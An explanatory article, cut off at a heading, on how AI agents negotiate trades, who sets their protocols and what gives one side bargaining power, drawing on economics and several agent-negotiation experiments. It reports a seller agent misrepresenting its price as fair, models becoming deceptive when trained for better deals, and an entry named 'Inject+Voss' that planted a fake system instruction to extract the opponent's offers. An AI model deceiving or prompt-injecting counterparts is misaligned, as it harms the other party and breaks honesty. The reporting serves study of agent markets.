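# Who Sets the Rules When AI Agents Trade, and Whether Self-Set Protocols Favour the Powerful

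## Agents, transactions and protocols

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as negotiating or paying, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents already search for goods, compare prices and complete purchases, and some companies now use them to sell. When one agent buys from another, both need rules for how to phrase an offer, who may make one, what counts as acceptance, and what happens if the goods or the money never arrive. Computer scientists call such a set of rules a protocol. Usually the agents follow a protocol that someone else wrote. But agents that can negotiate a price can in principle also negotiate the rules for settling it, and it is an open question whose interests those rules will suit.

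Hotel booking is a convenient example because AI agents already handle parts of it. Travellers use AI mainly to choose where to stay, which the trade calls discovery, according to Marketplace's *What role will AI play in travel and hospitality?* (2026). Only 2% of leisure travellers would let AI book a trip for them, according to Entrepreneur's *Hilton’s AI Trip Planner Wants To Book Your Travel*, but tools that can do so already exist. Engadget's *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026) describes an assistant that checks live availability and reserves the room in the same conversation. A traveller's agent that haggles with a hotel's agent still appears mostly in experiments and design studies.

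### One booking from start to finish

*From Conversations to Commitments*, by Eberhardt and Habiba of IBM (2026), traces a hypothetical airline's purchase of 120 rooms for stranded passengers. The prices in this example come from that paper, but here a single traveller wants one room, and the limits on each side are invented.

The traveller tells her agent to find a room near the airport for one night, at no more than 660 dirhams. The agent searches a directory, picks a hotel and checks that the agent claiming to represent the hotel really belongs to it. Discovery ends there and does not give the traveller's agent authority to buy. Her agent discloses the date and location but not her price limit. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that, in the airline case, a hotel that learned late in the evening that the airline still needed eighty rooms would have reason to raise its price.

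The hotel's agent opens at 640. The traveller's agent counters with 560, and the hotel's agent makes a final offer of 600. Each offer is separate and may have its own cancellation terms, so a check that the traveller's side ran on the first offer does not cover the last.

Acceptance therefore has to name the exact version accepted. In Eberhardt and Habiba's proposed design, software that the agent cannot bypass sets aside the full 600 dirhams before the acceptance goes out. The hotel's software then checks that a room is free and, in a single step, allocates the room and records a confirmation. If no room is left, it records that the offer is closed, and it can never record both a confirmation and a closure.

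Payment comes later, and commercial systems add their own checks at this point. The Paypers' *Katanox partners with Mobi.AI* describes one that rechecks the rate, cancellation terms and payment conditions just before a booking completes, and stops the transaction if the sum exceeds what the traveller authorised.

Suppose the hotel confirms but the message is late. The traveller's agent has received nothing, so it cannot tell whether the hotel has decided. If the agent frees the 600 dirhams and books elsewhere, the traveller may owe for two rooms. Under the IBM design, the money stays reserved until evidence of a confirmation or a closure arrives, so it sits idle whenever the network fails.

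Good records do not prevent every dispute. Engadget repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller flying to Naples, Italy. Every message in such a booking could be valid and every payment authorised, but the traveller, the hotel or the company that supplied the agent would still have to bear the loss.

### What there is to divide

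Suppose the hotel would rather leave the room empty than sell it for less than 500 dirhams, and the traveller will pay at most 660. The surplus, or total gain from a deal, is the buyer's highest acceptable price minus the seller's lowest, which here is 160 dirhams. At a price of 600, the traveller gains 60 and the hotel gains 100. Any price between 500 and 660 leaves both better off than no deal, so both have a reason to agree, but they can still disagree about which price in that range to choose.

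Those limits depend on each side's outside option, which is what it gets without a deal with this partner. If an equally good hotel across the road offers a room at 620, the traveller's agent has no reason to pay more than 620 at the first hotel, so it would reject that hotel's opening offer of 640. The surplus from dealing with the first hotel shrinks to 120. The first hotel's outside option is the chance that another guest turns up that night.

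A completed deal may still serve the principal badly. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations between agents with private and partly conflicting goals, most of them between customers' and sellers' agents in hotel booking, car sales and supply purchasing. About 93% ended in a completed transaction, but some agents drifted into the other side's role, at rates from 5% to 70% depending on the model and the kind of deal. Customers' agents did so more often than sellers'. In one hotel conversation, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted. A count of completed bookings therefore does not show who got the surplus. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

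### Rules and moves

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, define a protocol as the rules by which agents come to agreements, including the kinds of deals they can make and the permitted sequence of offers and counter-offers. A strategy is the way an agent behaves under those rules. They compare the protocol to the rules for moving chess pieces, and the strategy to the way a player decides on the next move. In the booking, the rule that the hotel makes the first offer is part of the protocol, while the hotel's choice to open at 640 is part of its strategy.

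The two computer scientists drew the distinction because they wanted to design the interaction itself, for machines with different owners and goals, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied how to program a machine to do well in a given interaction. They list five things a designer might want from a protocol: efficiency, stability, simplicity, no central decision-maker, and symmetry, so that agents do not have to play different roles. The list does not include an even split of the gains; the closest item is symmetry, which they defend mainly as a way to keep things simple.

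In agent commerce, the word "protocol" covers different things, one of which is message format. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describe negotiation protocols as fixing the syntax and meaning of messages and which messages an agent may send. Most of the protocols that companies have published for agents, such as Agent2Agent and the Agent Payments Protocol, deal largely with message format and with proving that an agent has authority to pay. Eberhardt and Habiba note that exchanging messages through Agent2Agent does not settle the commercial terms of a deal.

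Market rules settle who may make an offer, when, and at what price. In a simulated negotiation in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), for example, a hotel owner's agent and a cleaning company's agent have at most 50 rounds to agree on a contract. The owner acts first in each round, all prices must be multiples of $100, and either side may walk away at any time. All of these rules could affect the result, though none concerns how to write a message. If the earlier room booking allowed only one offer, made by the hotel, and the traveller's agent could only accept or reject it, the hotel's agent could ask 640 dirhams and the traveller's agent would accept because 640 is below its limit. The hotel would then get 140 of the 160 dirhams of surplus instead of 100, with the same agents, limits and message format. (The hotel could not have done this with the rival room at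 620, so a good outside option protects a party even under unfavourable rules.) The booking flow in Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* on its Universal Commerce Protocol for hotels resembles the single-offer rule more than haggling, because the hotel's system supplies a live price, the hotel's terms apply, and the traveller must accept them to book.

Remedies are what a party can fall back on when a deal fails, and they are the only part of the protocol that still matters to the traveller in the wrong Naples. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a buyer and a seller may each fear that the other will not honour the deal, and that currency, credit cards and consumer protection law each address part of that fear.

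### Equilibrium

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. A game can have several Nash equilibria, and none is guaranteed to be efficient or fair.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein ask for something similar when they require stability, meaning that no company should gain by rebuilding its agent to behave manipulatively. The idea also applies to the choice of a protocol. Suppose the two agents must first settle on one of two rules. Under the first, the hotel makes the only offer and asks 640, so the hotel gains 140 and the traveller gains 20. Under the second, the traveller's agent makes the only offer and bids 520, so the hotel gains 20 and the traveller gains 140. If the agents insist on different rules, there is no deal and both get nothing. Agreement on either rule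 is an equilibrium, since a party that switches alone loses its gain. Both sides prefer either rule to no deal, but each prefers the rule that lets it make the offer.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom discusses games of this type in *An institutional approach to CPR self-governance* (1990), a chapter of her book *Governing the Commons*. (A CPR is a common-pool resource, such as a fishery.) Drawing on the work of Robert Bates, she notes that the equilibria of these games may reward participants unequally, so people who all want a new rule are still likely to disagree about which one to adopt.

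### Rules about rules

Ostrom studied how fishers, farmers and others who share a resource come to govern it themselves. She distinguished three levels of rules, each determining how people can change the one above it in this table. The last column applies her levels to the hotel booking.

| Level | What the rules settle | In the booking |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Day-to-day decisions | The hotel's agent offers first, and the traveller's agent has an hour to reply |
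| Collective-choice | How the operational rules are made | The two agents may change the order of offers if both consent |
| Constitutional | Who is eligible to take part, and how the collective-choice rules are made | A booking platform decides which agents have a say, and that changes need the consent of both sides |

When agents "set their own protocol", they are acting at the collective-choice level. They pause bargaining over the price to bargain over how to bargain. Somebody has already decided that they may do so, which agents take part, and whether one of them can block a change. Ostrom states that opening the operational rules to choice does not also open the deeper rules, which are usually harder to change. So agents set their own protocol only down to a certain level. Two agents that freely choose the order of their offers may be doing so on a platform that neither they nor their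 principals helped design.

People with no power to change their rules live in what Ostrom calls a "single-tier world", where they can only choose a strategy within the bounds they are given. An agent that books for a small travel agency through a large platform may well be in that position. Parties who can reach other levels can also try forum-shopping. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, describes how participants who feel badly served in one arena try to shift the question to another. For example, a hotel chain that cannot get the agents it deals with to order offers the way it wants could take the matter to the platform or a regulator.

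Ostrom's levels apply imperfectly to AI agents. Her cases are human communities, many of them with long histories, whereas agents can be copied, replaced or reconfigured, as Törnberg (2026) points out in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*. He uses the same three levels and argues that humans should keep authority over collective purposes and constraints while agents have freedom within them. He treats the rules' effect on agents' behaviour as a question for experiments that place matched populations of agents under different rules. Ostrom counts something as a rule only if most of those affected know of it and expect others to monitor and punish violations. A protocol that two agents write into their conversation, with no one to enforce it, would not yet meet that standard.

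### Who will build the institutions

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh start from the premise that markets need a great deal of law to work. Property law gives a hotel something to sell, contract law makes an accepted offer binding, and agency law determines when a clerk's promise commits the employer. Private institutions also support markets. Merchants kept records of each other's conduct and formed clubs that could exclude cheats, and these arrangements played a significant part in the commercial revolution, before the regulatory state emerged.

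Hadfield and Koh write that all of this was built "by and for human agents", and that parts of it fit AI agents poorly. Under ordinary agency law, a principal answers for what an agent does within its actual or apparent authority. This assumes that the principal can set and enforce limits on that authority. Hadfield and Koh doubt that users will reliably be able to do so as instructions become more general, such as "go make $1 million". They conclude that AI agents will need digital institutions to structure their transactions and settle their disputes, and they discuss registration and licensing among the possibilities. They are less definite about who should build these institutions, and ask whether public or private bodies should regulate. Agents that write their own protocols would be another candidate, at least for setting the operational rules.

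Whether that would favour the powerful depends on two separate claims, one about advantage under the rules and the other about advantage in choosing them. Suppose the hotel ends up with most of the surplus. It may have the better agent, one that gets 630 where another would have got 600 under the same rules. An experimenter can test for this by holding the protocol fixed and swapping the agents, and Hadfield and Koh cite bargaining experiments that found "large disparities" between agents in the deals they obtained. Alternatively, the hotel may have got a protocol that suits it, such as the single-offer rule, under which even a mediocre agent collects 140 of the 160 dirhams. Testing for this means holding the agents fixed, comparing protocols, and then finding out whether the stronger party tends to get the one it prefers. Evidence for the first claim does not establish the second, because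 a party whose agent does well under any rules has little reason to fight over them. A party that owns the platform may also do well with a poor negotiator, since it may never need to haggle.

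## What makes one agent more powerful than another

Bargaining power is whatever lets a party take a larger share of the surplus. A more capable model is one source of it. But even a hotel whose agent haggles badly can hold its price if it has other guests waiting or loses nothing by waiting until tomorrow. Most experiments with AI agents change only the model, so they measure only part of what makes a party strong. Economists have studied the other parts for much longer and have a simple formula for how each one changes a price.

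### How power changes a price

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for how two rational bargainers divide a gain. As *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the solution predicts that they split the gain equally if they have equally good fallbacks. A later version gives each side a weight, so the split can be uneven.

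Suppose a seller will accept no less than *s* and a buyer will pay no more than *b*. At a price *p*, the buyer gains *b* − *p* and the seller gains *p* − *s*. Let *β*, a number between 0 and 1, be the buyer's weight, which leaves the seller with 1 − *β*. The predicted price is the one that makes this product as large as possible:

(*b* − *p*)^*β* × (*p* − *s*)^(1 − *β*)

Taking the logarithm and setting its derivative to zero gives *β*/(*b* − *p*) = (1 − *β*)/(*p* − *s*). Solving for the price gives

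*p* = *s* + (1 − *β*)(*b* − *s*)

In words, the seller gets its floor plus a fraction of the surplus equal to its weight.

If the seller's floor is 60 and the buyer's ceiling is 100, the surplus is 40. With equal weights, the price is 80 and each side gains 20. If a rival buyer then offers the seller 80, the floor rises to 80, the surplus from this deal falls to 20, and the price rises to 90. If there is no rival offer but the buyer's weight is 0.7, the price is 60 + 0.3 × 40, or 72.

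In some economic models of alternating offers, however, a rival offer affects the price only if it beats what the seller would have got anyway, so an offer of 80 would leave the price unchanged at 80.

The weight is harder to interpret than the floor and the ceiling, because nobody can observe it except through the prices it is meant to explain. A weight of 0.7 records that the buyer got 70% of the surplus without giving a reason. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied one possible reason, which is patience. In his model two sides take turns to make offers, and each round of delay makes the gain worth less to them. Let *δ* be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives one round later, with one figure for the buyer and one for the seller. If the buyer makes the first offer, it has to give the seller only as much as the seller would get by refusing and making the next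 offer itself. The same holds for the seller when its turn comes. Putting the two conditions together, the buyer's share is

(1 − *δ*_seller) / (1 − *δ*_buyer × *δ*_seller)

If both figures are 0.9, the buyer gets about 53%, slightly more than half because it moved first. If the seller's figure drops to 0.4 because delay hurts it badly, the buyer gets about 94%.

Both models assume that each side knows the other's limits. Agents usually don't know them, and a party can profit from that. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), both agents ran on Anthropic's AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The seller could accept as little as $1.29 but offered $1.95, 51% more, as a "fair price", and the buyer had no way to check. When the researchers trained models by rewarding them for better deals, the models became deceptive in several different training set-ups.

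### What belongs to the agent and what to its principal

A principal with a weak agent can replace it, but a principal with no alternatives or an urgent deadline will still have those problems after switching agents. The table sorts the main sources of power by how they affect the price and by who holds them.

| Source of power | How it changes the price | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Raises that side's weight | The agent, though the principal chooses it |
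| Outside option | Moves the floor or the ceiling | The principal |
| Patience | Raises that side's weight | The principal bears the real cost of delay, but can instruct the agent to act as if waiting were cheap |
| Commitment | Moves the floor or ceiling that the other side faces | The principal gives the instruction, and the agent has to stick to it |
| Trading volume | Makes any one failed deal matter less | The principal |
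| Control of access | Worsens the other side's outside option, or takes a fee before bargaining starts | The principal, or a platform that belongs to neither side |

A principal benefits from an outside option only if its agent uses it when bargaining. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) tested models in six scenarios that varied the strength of the buyer's or seller's fallback and the time pressure they faced. The models largely ignored these differences. Sellers in a weak position still opened with very high prices, and models tended to concede more when they were strong and less when they were weak. Only GPT-4.1-nano conceded less when it had the advantage. A company that finds a rival supplier could therefore gain little from it if its agent ignores that option when bargaining.

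Commitment works differently, because the principal gains by giving up some of its freedom. Hadfield and Koh recall the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 argument that a party can gain by delegating the bargaining to someone whose incentives differ from its own. Typically the principal wants an agent who is less desperate than it is to reach agreement. Suppose the seller with a floor of 60 sends an agent that will never accept less than 85. If the buyer believes this, it has to treat 85 as the floor, and with equal weights the price rises from 80 to 92.50, even though the seller has no better product, rival buyer or cleverer agent.

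This is hard to arrange with human agents, because a principal has limited control over what a person wants. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely. They sketch a two-stage game in which the humans first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain. The danger is that both sides do this. If the buyer in the example sends an agent that will never pay more than 75, no price satisfies both agents, and a surplus of 40 is lost even though both principals would have been happy with 80. Hadfield and Koh call this a "race to the bottom".

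A tough agent helps its principal only if the other side knows that the agent is tough and that the principal cannot soften it. An instruction in a private prompt doesn't meet this condition, because the other side cannot see it and the principal can rewrite it at any time. Hadfield and Koh mention that AI agents might be able to read each other's source code and act on what they find. That would make a commitment visible, unlike a salesperson's orders, but companies would have to let the people they bargain with inspect their agents.

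Trading volume mostly helps large companies. Liang and Xu (2026) note in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A supplier that fails to reach a deal may lose an important customer, while Walmart loses one supplier among thousands. A company that makes so many deals can also learn from them. Bergemann and colleagues cite a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which experienced traders captured more of the surplus and more patient buyers paid lower prices. Those traders were people, however, and experience is only one benefit of high volume.

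Whoever controls access may not need to bargain. Suppose the buyer and seller in the example can meet only on one platform, which charges the seller 10 per sale. The seller now needs at least 70 to cover its floor of 60 and the fee. With equal weights, the price is 85, the buyer and seller gain 15 each, and the platform collects 10. The platform's share depends on the fee it can impose, not on its negotiating skill. None of the experiments described below varied trading volume or control of access, so they provide evidence mainly on how the model, its instructions and its patience affect power.

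### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which agents traded real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's messaging system. They could not ask the employees for approval along the way.

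Anthropic ran four versions of this market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know how the versions differed or which one's trades they would have to honour. The binding version was one of the all-Opus markets, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Because the models were assigned at random, the difference between Opus and Haiku users is unlikely to come from what they owned or wanted.

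Opus users completed 2.07 more deals on average than Haiku users. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so the seller's advantage was about 13% of the mean price. Some individual gaps were much larger. The same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle from the same seller for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Items offered by Opus agents were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but this difference was not statistically significant.

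Participants hardly noticed the difference, rating the fairness of deals by Opus agents at 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. That split could easily arise by chance, although with only 28 people the test could also have missed a real preference. If people on the losing side cannot tell that their agent is costing them money, they have no reason to replace it.

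Instructions made less difference than the model. Some participants told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. The agents could follow instructions about style, since one bargained throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy at its principal's request. But their opponents could not see the instructions, so an order to be tough did not work as a commitment in Schelling's sense.

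The experiment has several limits. The participants were volunteers from one firm who traded with their own colleagues, and the stakes were small. Newer models have since replaced both Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The price estimates come only from completed deals, and Anthropic acknowledges that they would overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities. Both models came from the same company, so the experiment did not test trades between agents built on different companies' models.

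### Tests with simulated purchases

Simulations don't involve real goods, but they allow many more pairings. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate. They used real retail prices for 100 products and sampled 50 of these for the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with five different buyer budgets and at most 30 rounds of negotiation.

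The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5, the weakest model, always sold, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with up to 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 always bought. GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5, and DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much. GPT-3.5 closed many deals, but on thin margins. Zhu, Sun and colleagues also compared six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and found that the larger versions got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

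Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers lose about 2% of the price when their agent is weaker than the seller's. That can be a much larger fraction of what either side stood to gain, because the parties bargain only over the surplus, which is often a small part of the price. Weak agents also made mistakes that have little to do with bargaining. In one case, an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500.

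Bergemann and colleagues directly measured how much of the surplus each agent captured. Five models from 2025 bargained over 600 products in 15,000 negotiations, with every model meeting every other as both buyer and seller. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 took an average of 77.0% of the surplus, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3. The gap was widest between buyers. An o3 buyer captured 61.8% against DeepSeek-V3, while a Gemini 2.5 Flash buyer captured 11.6% against o3.

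In the transcripts, o3 seems to have done this by asking for a high price first and then conceding quickly enough to close the sale. Its opening price as a seller averaged about three times its floor, compared with about twice for the other models. It reached agreement in 95.6% of the sales where a deal was possible, the highest rate of any seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded readily as a buyer, yet it got the smallest share of the surplus and completed the fewest purchases.

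Part of the sellers' advantage may come from the rules, because the seller always posted the first price. But the seller got only 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 bargained against itself, compared with 67.7% when o3 did. Going first seems to have helped a model much more when it used the opening to set an extreme price. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a rule from the effect of skill by looking at one pair of agents.

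### Patience and provider in supply chains

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. Neither side had an outside option. The researchers gave each agent a discount factor, the *δ* in Rubinstein's model, and told both agents the two values.

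Patience had a strong effect on who got the surplus. When the buyer was patient and the seller was not (0.9 and 0.4), buyers got 70.9% of it on average. When these values were reversed, they got 40.2%. The theoretical benchmark predicts a much wider range, from about 91% to about 13%, so the models split the surplus more evenly than theory predicts. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment could explain, compared with 8% for model capability. However, all the factors together explained only about 15% of the total variation, and the 90% figure depends on how widely the researchers chose to vary patience.

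Capability mattered more for avoiding bad deals. The oldest and weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest models never did. A small firm with a cheap agent may therefore be at greater risk from its own agent's arithmetic errors than from the other side's bargaining.

When both agents came from the same company, the stronger model got a larger share of the surplus. Buying from a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2%. The advantage was clearer on the selling side, as the GPT-5.2 buyer's share rose to 52.3% when GPT-5-mini was selling. The pattern did not hold across companies. In matches between the companies' best models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 66.7% of the surplus as a buyer and 47.9% as a seller, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% as a seller.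 When Qwen3-Max bargained against itself, the buyer got 91.4%. It appears to have conceded easily when selling, even though it was among the most capable models by the study's other measures.

The same experiment bears on Schelling's idea. Liang and Xu distinguish the principal's real cost of delay from the patience that the principal writes into the agent's instructions. The two can differ because a round between agents takes seconds, while the principal's deadline may be tomorrow morning or weeks away. When delay was moderately costly to the seller (a real figure of 0.7), seven of the nine models earned their principal more if their instructions gave a more patient figure of 0.9. A seller in a hurry could therefore gain by instructing the agent to be more patient than the seller was. For buyers, the best setting varied by model, and when delay cost little, five of the nine did better with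 instructions that made them less patient than their principal.

In the experiment, though, each agent received the other's figure as a fact. An agent in a real market would have to guess how long the other side could wait, and would have good reason to distrust a seller that said it was in no hurry. Liang and Xu did not test that situation, or the one in which both principals tune their agents against each other.

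### A competition between instructions

Project Deal found little effect from telling an agent to be aggressive, but a much larger contest found that instructions can matter a great deal. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people to write prompts for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that entrants came from more than 40 countries and could practise on the sale of a used lamp before submitting their final prompts. The agents then met in a round robin to negotiate the sale of a chair, a rental contract and the terms of a job.

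Agents with warm (friendly and empathetic) prompts did better on all the main measures, including the chance of a deal. Dominant agents were good at claiming value for themselves, but they tended to have long conversations, which often ended without agreement. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an entry called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to be ruthless. Other agents walked away from it so often that it claimed little value. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", built rapport and used what it learned to press for a better price, and did well at both.

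These results depended on the other side being free to leave. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one party has very poor alternatives, since that party may keep negotiating however badly it is treated. A dominant buyer could then sensibly choose a ruthless agent, even though such an agent failed in a tournament of rough equals.

One of the best agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", relied on a trick that would be unlikely to work on a person. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the other agent to list its offers from opening to final and promising that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. It then used the answers to push for better terms. In the formula, this amounts to learning the other side's floor or ceiling. Opponents rated their dealings with this agent among the worst in the competition, but each negotiation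 was a single encounter, so the bad impression could not hurt it in a later deal. The trick might gain an agent less in a market where agents remember each other, or where companies patch the weakness.

The contrast with Project Deal probably has more than one cause. The competition's entrants wrote whole strategies and could test them, while Anthropic's employees gave an interviewer a few preferences. The competition also included tactics that go far beyond tone. Anthropic notes that its finding is in some tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed.

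### Where the gap between agents narrows

Software around a model can make up for some of its weakness. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on negotiation cases from a business-school course, with and without extra software. At each turn, the software prompted the model to work out what the other side wanted and to plan its next steps. The weaker models improved a lot and the strongest only a little, which narrowed the gap between them. The effect was largest in negotiations over several issues at once, where a negotiator can give way on one issue in return for another.

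The same work also reports how much value two agents create when both run on the same model. On a scale where pairs of business students averaged 0.874, the added planning software raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.754 to 0.860 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.800 to 0.903, while GPT-5 rose only from 0.960 to 0.970. These gains are in the total surplus, and they don't by themselves show who would get it. They are still encouraging for a small trader, since planning software may be cheaper than the best model. But a rich opponent can install it too, and GPT-5 had the highest score both with and without it.

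Zhu, Cui and colleagues also matched GPT-5 against the students. When the students were selling a property and price was the only issue, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus. In a negotiation over seven terms of a job, for which the students had just been coached, the students took 53.8% and GPT-5 took the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. An advantage in bargaining over price can therefore disappear in a more complex negotiation, although the coaching may also have helped the students close the gap.

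*LLM Rationalis?* goes further and concludes that better models don't negotiate better. This is hard to reconcile with the clear rankings in the larger tournaments. The conclusion rests on four models, and the researchers looked at whether the models adapted to their situation as people do, which an agent can fail to do while still getting good prices. The supply-chain results support a more limited conclusion, that general capability is an unreliable guide to who will win when the agents come from different companies. Liang and Xu expect differences between providers to persist but warn that the exact shares and rankings will change as companies update their models.

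The agents in these experiments had no say over the rules. Liang and Xu fixed the number of rounds, Bergemann and colleagues had the seller post the first price, and Zhu, Sun and colleagues had the buyer open the conversation. Project Deal gave agents the most freedom, because Anthropic set no procedure for haggling. Even so, Anthropic's software chose at random which agent would act next, and the company decided in advance that its employees would honour the agreed trades. The experiments are good evidence that unequal agents can get unequal deals under rules they did not negotiate, but none tested whether the stronger agent would also get rules more favourable to it.

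## When a protocol is biased

People who call a trading protocol unfair may mean that the results are unequal, that the protocol itself changes the parties' shares, or that some parties had no say in it. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Suppose two companies agree to toss a coin before each negotiation to decide whose agent opens. One company has a much better agent, which takes 70% of the surplus whether it opens or not. The results are unequal, but both companies chose the rule and it gives neither of them an edge. Now suppose a weak agent usually gets 35% of the surplus, and the two sides agree that it will always make the final offer, which raises its share to 50%. The rule shifted 15 percentage points of the surplus to the weak agent, yet the results are equal and both sides consented. Finally, suppose a platform imposes a message format on two evenly matched agents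 that would split the surplus evenly under any format. Their principals had no say in the format, but it didn't change their shares.

A protocol is biased if it gives one kind of party a larger share of the gains from trade than a feasible alternative would with the same agents, and greater efficiency does not explain the difference. The favoured party could be sellers, fast responders or owners of the best models. The word "bias" is best kept for this shift in shares because it can be detected from prices, unlike whether the right people had a say in the rules.

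### The fixed-agent test

An experimenter can find the source of an advantage by changing the rule while keeping the same agents, then changing the agents while keeping the same rule. In an invented example, a strong agent sells to a weak one, and they divide a surplus of 100. The strong agent gets 60 under rule A, where the seller makes the first offer, and 52 under rule B, where both sides reveal their opening prices at the same time. Because only the rule changed, the 8-point difference comes from using rule A instead of rule B.

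Swapping the agents shows who benefits from those 8 points. The table gives the seller's share.

| | Strong agent sells | Weak agent sells |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 60 | 56 |
| Rule B | 52 | 48 |

Under rule B, the strong agent gets 52 in either role, so its skill is worth 2 points and the rule favours neither side. Under rule A, even the weak agent gets 56 when it sells, so the rule favours sellers. It favours strong agents only in a market where they do most of the selling.

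Suppose instead that the weak agent got only 40 when it sold under rule A. The strong agent would then get 60 in either role, and the rule would turn the same gap in skill into a 10-point advantage instead of a 2-point one. Bergemann and colleagues found that posting the first price helped o3 much more than DeepSeek-V3, which hints at this kind of bias.

These figures assume that both rules produce the same total. If failed deals cut the total under rule B from 100 to 80, the weak agent's 48% would be worth 38.4, less than the 40 it gets under rule A. Both agents would then be better off under rule A, even though it gives the strong agent a larger share. This would not justify rule A if another rule could produce the full 100 without favouring the strong agent.

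Records of what the agents did may not reveal a rule's effect. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, simulated a market in which software agents plan routes and someone copies an agent's planning skill. Under one set of rules, the copy became a new supplier and kept its earnings. Under another, the original owner licensed the copy and collected the payment. The agents completed the same 64 tasks by the same paths and at the same times, and only the ownership records and accounts differed.

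### Choosing the baseline

Almost any rule is biased compared with some alternative, so anyone who calls a rule biased has to name the alternative. Suppose the invented case also had a rule C, under which the weak agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The weak agent gets 60, the strong agent gets 30, and 10 is lost because some offers fail.

An equal split is the simplest baseline. Rule A gives the strong agent 10 points more than that, and rule B gives it 2 more. But a party may have less power for reasons unrelated to the rule. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain experiment, impatient buyers facing patient sellers got less than half the surplus, but about three times the share that bargaining theory predicted.

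Another baseline is the feasible rule that is best for the weaker side. By that standard even rule B is biased, because it gives the weak agent 48 and rule C would give it 60. Few rules would meet this standard, and it leaves out what the strong agent loses.

A third approach is to ask which rule people would choose if they did not know which party they would be, an idea associated with the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Someone with an even chance of being either party can expect 50 under rule A, 50 under rule B and 45 under rule C, so they would reject rule C. Rules A and B have the same average, but a cautious person would pick rule B, where the worst result is 48 rather than 40. The case against rule A therefore depends on how much people dislike risk.

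A company can choose a protocol impartially only if it doesn't know how good its agent is. If a rule magnifies skill, a company with a strong agent will prefer that rule even without knowing whether it will buy or sell. The protocol companies would choose without knowing their agents' skill seems the most useful baseline for agent markets, because it takes into account the surplus lost as well as how the rest is divided. But a company that has already paid for the best model has little reason to accept this baseline.

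### Same agents, different rules

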